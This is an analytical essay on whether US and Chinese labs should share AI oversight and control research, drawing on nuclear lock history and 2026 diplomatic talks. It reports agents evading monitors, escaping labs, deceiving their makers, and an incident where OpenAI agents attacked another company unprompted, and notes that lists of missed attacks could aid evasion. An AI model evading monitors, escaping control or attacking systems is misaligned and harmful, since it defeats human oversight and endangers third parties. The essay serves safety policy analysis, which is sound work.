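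The Americans favoured CORRTEX, which measures the explosion's shock wave from a few yards away, over the alternative of measuring seismic waves from a great distance. The Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat* reported just before the first explosion that each side would test both methods and share its data. That explosion took place in Nevada in August 1988, and the second at Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Central Asia, in September. According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Lab-to-Lab*, the results helped the two governments agree on a verification protocol, and the treaty came into force in 1990.

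According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, the experiment was the first chance for scientists from the two countries' weapons laboratories to work together. So they managed a demanding technical project before they had much reason to trust each other. This suggests that a narrow joint project can build trust as well as depend on it. It doesn't refute Ding, because the scientists only had to measure the bombs and could do so without revealing how the bombs worked.

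AI labs could run a similar experiment, in which an American and a Chinese team each plant a fault in an open-weight model and see whether the other team's auditing method finds it. Neither would have to reveal a frontier model, and both would learn which method works better. Bucknall and colleagues likewise conclude that research on verification and shared protocols may be among the better areas for rivals to cooperate on. But the nuclear experiment helped check a limit both governments had already accepted. American and Chinese labs have no common limit on AI development to check, so they would have less reason to settle a disagreement about methods.

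### Which AI methods are like locks

The AI safeguards most like the early PALs are those outside the model. For example, a lab might require two people to approve any agent's request to change the code that trains the lab's models. The lab could describe this rule to anyone without revealing how it trained the agent. Much the same is true of shutdown procedures, limits on what an agent can access, and many warnings about failures.

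Giving a rival a grader for work that people can't judge is more like giving it a part of the bomb than a lock for one. An early warhead would still have worked without its lock, but a model trained without its grader would be a different and probably less capable model.

Monitors that read a model's internal activity are more like the later PALs, because a recipient fitting one to its own model may need a lot of help from people who know how the original works. RAND also sees a risk in sharing research into how models work internally, because it has occasionally inspired more efficient designs. Such designs would be especially useful to Chinese companies short of chips.

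RAND concludes that the United States would be safer if it avoided technical cooperation with China and instead discussed subjects such as risk management and incident reporting. That is a sensible start, but how much the work reveals matters more than whether it is technical. A shutdown procedure is technical but reveals very little about a model, while a candid incident report could reveal much more, as OpenAI's account of the July incident did.

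The history of PALs may also be a reason to share early. Designers made PALs more secure by building them further into the weapon, which made them harder to share. Most AI control measures are still outside the model. If labs start to build them into training, an explanation of these measures that would be harmless today could reveal much more in a few years.

### Where the comparison breaks down

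Kennedy could order locks for American weapons, and his administration could decide what to tell Moscow. Nobody has that authority over the safety research of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. A company that helps a rival may also lose customers, a risk the US government did not face when Soviet weapons became safer. But a company can often publish a simple safeguard without asking anyone, which a warhead designer could not do.

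Ownership matters on the receiving side too. The Soviet government controlled every Soviet warhead, so it could apply a good idea to its whole arsenal. An American lab that persuades Alibaba to adopt a safeguard would still have to persuade DeepSeek separately.

A permissive action link (PAL) has to stop a person who doesn't have the code. Engineers can test it by trying to break it, and the warhead plays no part in the attempt to get past the lock. An AI monitor, by contrast, has to catch a system that may be trying to evade it and that becomes more capable with each new version. Because a method that works in 2026 may fail in 2027, a single disclosure like McNaughton's speech would not be enough. Rivals would have to keep updating one another, which is closer to the long exchange with Russia and requires more trust.

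After Hiroshima, no government needed persuading that an accidental nuclear explosion would be terrible. Hatz lists the lack of comparable agreement about AI among the main differences between the two fields. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that joint safety research might succeed even if other attempts at cooperation fail. Such research would make whoever first deploys an AI far more capable than people more likely to know how to align it. If the paper is right about the danger, each side has at least as much reason to help as Washington had in 1962. But a government that doesn't believe in the danger may be slow to use the help.

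**Hidden weaknesses.** A Chinese lab might worry about hidden weaknesses in American safety tools, much as Pakistan worried about a kill switch. The lab can read a testing tool's code and rewrite it if necessary, but a trained monitor is much harder to inspect, because its behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody fully understands. The lab would probably rather have instructions for training its own monitor, though these would also reveal more about the sender's methods.

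Soviet spies obtained atomic bomb secrets from the Manhattan Project despite its strict security. Hatz cites the philosopher Toby Ord's conclusion that similar security would not stop the key ideas behind powerful AI from leaking, and that rival teams would stay close behind. Spies are likely to look first for whatever makes a model more capable, so a lab that withholds its safeguards could leave a rival with a stolen model and no good way to control it.

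### Locks and readiness

The American use of PALs also offers a fairly clear case of risk compensation. Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, were so worried about the security of nuclear weapons sent to European allies that they stopped sending them until plans to install PALs were under way, according to the National Security Archive. The locks made the weapons safer but also made the government willing to send more.

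The locks may still have been worthwhile, since weapons already in Europe needed them and may well have posed a greater danger than the new ones. Sharing a monitor with a Chinese lab would involve the same trade-off. It could make the agents the lab already runs safer, but it could also lead the lab to deploy agents it has been holding back.

### Saying only what won't work

American scientists helped France with its PALs in the early 1970s while revealing less than full cooperation would have. The French described what they were developing, and the Americans told them when they were on the wrong track. The Americans called this "negative guidance" and used it to get round legal limits on what they could share.

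An AI lab could do the same with a method too sensitive to share. A Chinese team might describe its plan for a monitor, and an American engineer might reply that agents would soon learn to evade it. This could save the Chinese team months of work without revealing the American design. But each rejected plan rules something out, so a team that asked enough questions could work out much of what the Americans were doing.

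## Sharing between the United States and China

The nuclear cases suggest judging a transfer by how much it reveals, but an AI lab might want to send a rival anything from a checklist to a trained model. Bucknall and colleagues offer a way to compare different kinds of AI safety research. They describe four risks that a country takes when its researchers work with a rival's:

1. The work could advance the global frontier, meaning that AI everywhere becomes more capable of doing harm. They also count research that only makes a system easier to deploy.
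2. It could help the rival more than it helps the country that shares.
3. It could expose sensitive information, including secrets that aren't about AI. To estimate what an AI hacker could do to a country's networks, for example, researchers need to know those networks well.
4. It could give someone an opportunity to do harm, such as hiding a backdoor in software that both sides write.

Research spanning the two countries has advanced AI before. Microsoft opened a research lab in China in 1998, and in 2015 a team there introduced deep residual networks, which made it practical to train networks with many more layers. Large language models in both countries still depend on the idea.

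Bucknall and colleagues apply the four risks to four areas of research:

| Area | Example | Main worries | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming how much computing power a training run used | Inspectors learn about a data centre's hardware and security, or one side hides a flaw that lets it fake compliance | Less difficult |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | Countries or companies steer the standard to suit themselves | Less difficult |
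| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster or testing software | People use it for other purposes or tamper with it | More difficult |
| Evaluations | Measuring how well a model can hack | Testers reveal secrets, or tricks that also make a model more capable | More difficult |

"Protocols" here means written standards and codes of practice. In AI control research, the word usually means a procedure for running an untrusted model, such as having a second model check its work.

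Verification is well suited to sharing because the parties can limit it to confirming a claim one side has already made. The Open Skies Treaty, for example, let countries fly over each other's territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. Evaluations are less suited because testers have to find out the most a model can do, and their methods can also improve models. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" improved its answers on many tasks, which was as useful to developers as to testers. Bucknall and colleagues don't conclude that rivals should avoid the more difficult areas, and some testing software, such as the British government's Inspect, carries little risk of helping a rival build better models.

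### Applying the four risks to oversight and control

Bucknall and colleagues do not rate scalable oversight or AI control as fields, so most judgements below are inferences from their criteria. They do discuss one part of control research, testing whether a monitoring system catches attacks, including a model's attempts to evade it. In their view, cooperating on such tests doesn't seem to carry the same risks as cooperating on tests of the models.

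An American and a Chinese team could, for example, write a set of simulated attacks together, and each could run them against its own monitor in its own lab without having to show the other its best agents. They would probably want to keep the detailed results private, because someone could use a list of the attacks a monitor misses to evade it.

Sharing a grader for work that people can't judge raises all four risks. The grader helps train more capable models, and if the American lab already has it, only the Chinese lab becomes more capable. By the estimate used earlier, a method that halved the computing power needed for training would save a rival four to five months. The AI Security Institute found two Chinese models four to seven months behind the leading closed models at hacking. Sharing one such method could therefore remove much of the American lead, though few methods save that much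 computing power.

The grader would also reveal what kinds of work the lab is training its models to do. The sender could deliberately build the grader to ignore one rare security flaw. Training on its scores would then not teach models to avoid that flaw, and the recipient might not notice for years.

Experiments on oversight are much safer to share than graders. Researchers can use published stories and downloadable models to test whether debate helps a judge. If they find that some kind of grader rewards persuasive but wrong answers, labs in both countries learn to distrust it.

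Most control measures also do fairly well. A rule that two people must approve any change to the training code is close to what Bucknall and colleagues call a protocol, and it doesn't make a model more capable. Monitors are less clear-cut. They fall under the first risk because they make agents easier to deploy, so a lab that received one could use more agents for AI research.

### The talks of 2026

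The two governments first discussed AI at the highest level in 2023, when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping. Officials held talks devoted to AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November the two presidents agreed that people would keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons.

Donald Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026. The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thought the two countries would not be discussing AI if China were in the lead. The plan was to put American best practices and values into the guardrails and then "roll those out to the world". This would be a kind of one-way sharing. In June, Bessent called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI, according to Seth (2026), in *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*.

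On 20 September, Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed that each country alert the other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the Americans kept chip export controls out of the discussion. Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) confirmed that the two sides had discussed AI.

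Xi came to Washington a few days later. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026). The White House then announced that the two countries would set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. It also said that a new "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The two countries would also speed up work on military crisis communications, ABC News reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Beijing did not immediately comment on the White House statements, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), so the early details came only from the US side.

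The next day Trump told reporters that he would rather not cooperate with China on AI, because America was ahead by a lot. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, as quoted in *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). Bessent, by contrast, sees the American lead as the reason to talk. Trump also compared warnings about AI to climate change and other things he has called hoaxes.

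On 10 November, Bessent came closer to proposing an exchange of research. He said in a New York speech that he expected the dialogue to include an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The main result on AI was an agreement, reported afterwards by Bessent, that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That goes further than the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons, but neither side has explained how the new agreement would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The leaders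 still disagreed on regulation. Trump warned that it could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

It is not clear whether the Super Intelligence Dialogue also held its own round in November, as the White House had promised. If it did, neither government seems to have announced any exchange of research. The presidents expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

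### Incidents and research

Almost everything the two governments have agreed about AI concerns incidents or weapons. Suppose a Chinese company's agents escaped and began attacking American hospitals. An alert from Beijing could help the hospitals recognise and block the attack. It might save days, since OpenAI took four days to connect an intrusion at Hugging Face with its own tests after Hugging Face publicly disclosed it in July. But Beijing could send the alert without explaining how the agents got past their monitor, which other labs would need to know to prevent the next escape.

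Even the alerts need more work. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, the two sides had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). They also have to define a serious incident, with a threshold low enough that the first alert comes before the damage but high enough that not every failed test becomes a diplomatic message. Bucknall and colleagues would class a common definition as a protocol, so it should be among the easier things to agree on.

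Bessent's exchange on testing is the one item close to research. The governments could easily agree that testers should try a model with its filters off and give it several days for long tasks. Exchanging the prompts that bring out a model's best hacking would be much harder.

Testing before release also misses the risks a model poses while a lab uses it internally. The model behind most of the July attack was one that OpenAI used only internally. AI control matters most inside the labs, where a model may work for months before its release or never be released.

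### What export rules allow

American export rules cover information as well as goods. But the main rules for commercial technology, the Export Administration Regulations, exempt most information that its owner has published without limiting who can pass it on. Posting it on a public website counts as publishing. The exemption also covers a manuscript that an American sends to a foreign co-author, if they intend to publish it. So an American lab can publish a paper on debate or the code of a testing tool, and Alibaba may use it like anyone else.

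This exemption does not cover private exchanges. Whether a lab needs a licence for one depends on the technology, the recipient and the intended use. The Commerce Department keeps an "Entity List" of organisations it considers a security concern, which has included Huawei since 2019 and Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, since January 2025. Z.ai could legally download a monitoring program that OpenAI had put online, but OpenAI would generally need a licence to email Z.ai the same program without publishing it.

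A lab that shares a method with one Chinese company under contract can therefore face more legal trouble than a lab that publishes it. This is a problem for a monitor whose details would help attackers, because sharing it privately is safer than publishing it.

A joint government project would have a different problem. When the United States and China renewed their 1979 agreement on scientific cooperation in December 2024, they limited it to basic research and excluded critical and emerging technologies, a category in which the US government includes AI.

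Limits on access to the models come largely from the companies. OpenAI does not offer its services in China, and in 2025 Anthropic extended its own ban to Chinese-controlled foreign subsidiaries. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the parameters of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. The Trump administration dropped it in May, just before companies had to comply. Kaplan's figures suggest that the rule would soon have needed changing, since most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer operations than that.

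### The case against sharing

On 8 September 2026, about two weeks before Xi's visit, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models to build competitors, though distillation is not in itself illegal. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation in July as a standard technique. American labs do routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones, but the agencies objected to companies distilling other companies' models without permission.

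How much the Chinese companies gained is uncertain. An unnamed American official told Reuters that the US government saw distillation as the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one reason among several.

The accusations are a good reason not to give these companies special access to a model. They are also a reason not to offer them a grader as an online service, since a company could train a copy on the scores. They are a much weaker reason to withhold papers on AI control, which don't give anyone a model's outputs to learn from. Distillation may even strengthen the case for sharing control methods, because a company that copies an American model's abilities by training on its answers doesn't get the monitors and access limits the American lab built around it.

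A government that trusts its AI agents can give them more to do, including in its armed forces. An American lab that helped Alibaba monitor its agents could therefore end up helping the Chinese military, especially as a 2017 Chinese law requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work. This concern is strongest for anything that makes agents more reliable at long tasks, and weaker for shutdown procedures. The agreement that Bessent described after the Shenzhen meeting partly answers it. If both countries want people involved in major military decisions, each has some interest in the other being able to stop its own systems. But neither can yet check that the other is keeping its promise.

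An American negotiator could reasonably ask what China would give in return. Chinese labs have published far fewer safety papers relevant to extreme risks than the leading American labs have. The exchange looks less one-sided if it includes other research. DeepSeek described how it trained R1, while OpenAI kept most of its methods for reasoning models secret. Chinese labs could also offer incident reports and the results of tests on their unreleased models, which American labs can't get from published papers.

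A lack of reciprocity is a stronger objection to sharing graders than to sharing warnings. If a warning prevents an accident in China that would also have harmed Americans, the United States benefits even if China shares nothing in return. The more serious problem with sharing warnings is that nobody in Washington would know whether the Chinese lab had acted on them.

**Conflict with chip controls.** The United States is trying to slow Chinese AI by restricting its supply of computing power. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened those restrictions and extended them to overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent chips. Bessent said afterwards that Nvidia's second-tier H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy with a licence. Analysts thought the new limits would test the improvement in relations, according to CNA's *Warm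 embrace, fragile truce* (2026).

A better grader could let a lab get roughly twice as much out of each chip, so it would make little sense for the United States to share one with China while withholding chips. Sharing a monitor conflicts much less with that policy because a monitor uses some computing power, although it could still help a lab run more agents.

### The case for sharing

The main reason to share with China is that accidents in Chinese labs could harm Americans. OpenAI's agents attacked another company in July without anyone telling them to, and agents from a lab in Hangzhou could do the same across a border. Keeping ahead of China protects the United States from a deliberate attack but does little to prevent this kind of accident, which could be catastrophic if American labs are right about loss of control. Bessent said in November that the dialogue was meant to guard against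 shared risks, though he also saw China getting ahead as the biggest risk.

Sharing works only if the recipient takes the danger seriously, and there is now better evidence that some Chinese officials do. In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay saying that frontier models were already showing signs of escaping human constraints. It also warned that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet.

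An essay in a party journal isn't policy and doesn't oblige Alibaba to install anything. China also has a diplomatic interest in sounding responsible while asking for fewer limits on its technology. Still, Xi repeated in Washington and Shenzhen that AI must stay under human control, while the American president compared fears of AI to a hoax that same autumn. Doubts about whether a government believes AI is dangerous therefore apply at least as much to the United States as to China.

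**American use of Chinese models.** American companies also use Chinese models. On 20 November, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report naming Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the users of Chinese open-weight models, according to The Record. The chairs treated this as a security risk and wanted to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. But as long as American companies use these models, fewer Americans will have to deal with a fault if Alibaba trains it out of its models.

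Control methods and training methods would have to reach different companies, though. When Airbnb downloads a model from Alibaba, it doesn't get Alibaba's monitors, so Airbnb needs the control methods, and an American lab can share them with Airbnb without involving China. A way of training a model not to deceive its users is more useful to Alibaba, because one improved release reaches everybody who downloads it. American companies could retrain the models themselves, as Chen and colleagues did with some small Chinese ones, but each company would have to repeat the work or find someone who had already done it.

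American and Chinese researchers write more papers together than researchers from any other two countries. According to figures compiled by Bucknall and colleagues, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most common foreign partner of Americans working on AI safety, and it stayed ahead until at least 2022, the last year with complete figures. Most American safety papers have no foreign author. The figures cover AI safety broadly, so they don't show how many joint papers were about oversight or control, and they end before the rivalry reached its present level.

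Senior scientists from both sides have also agreed on some of the dangers. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together Western researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell with Chinese ones such as Andrew Yao. In Beijing in March 2024, they proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, including copying or improving itself without human approval and deceiving its makers about whether it could cross the other lines. In Venice that September, they called for research on ways to verify safety claims, the area that Bucknall and colleagues later rated as less difficult. In Shanghai in July 2025, they asked for more work on dealing with AI deception.

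Their statements focus more on what to prevent than on how to prevent it. Nobody could enforce the red line on deception without a reliable way to detect deception, which is a problem that research on scalable oversight and control tries to solve. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, which has contributors from companies in both countries, gives more technical detail but is also nonbinding.

The scientists can't commit their governments or the companies, but they can do some of the research themselves. An American and a Chinese university could run the joint test suggested earlier, with faults planted in an open-weight model, and publish everything. If they meant to publish from the start, they would rarely need an export licence. The results might not apply to the much more capable agents inside the labs, and only the labs could check.
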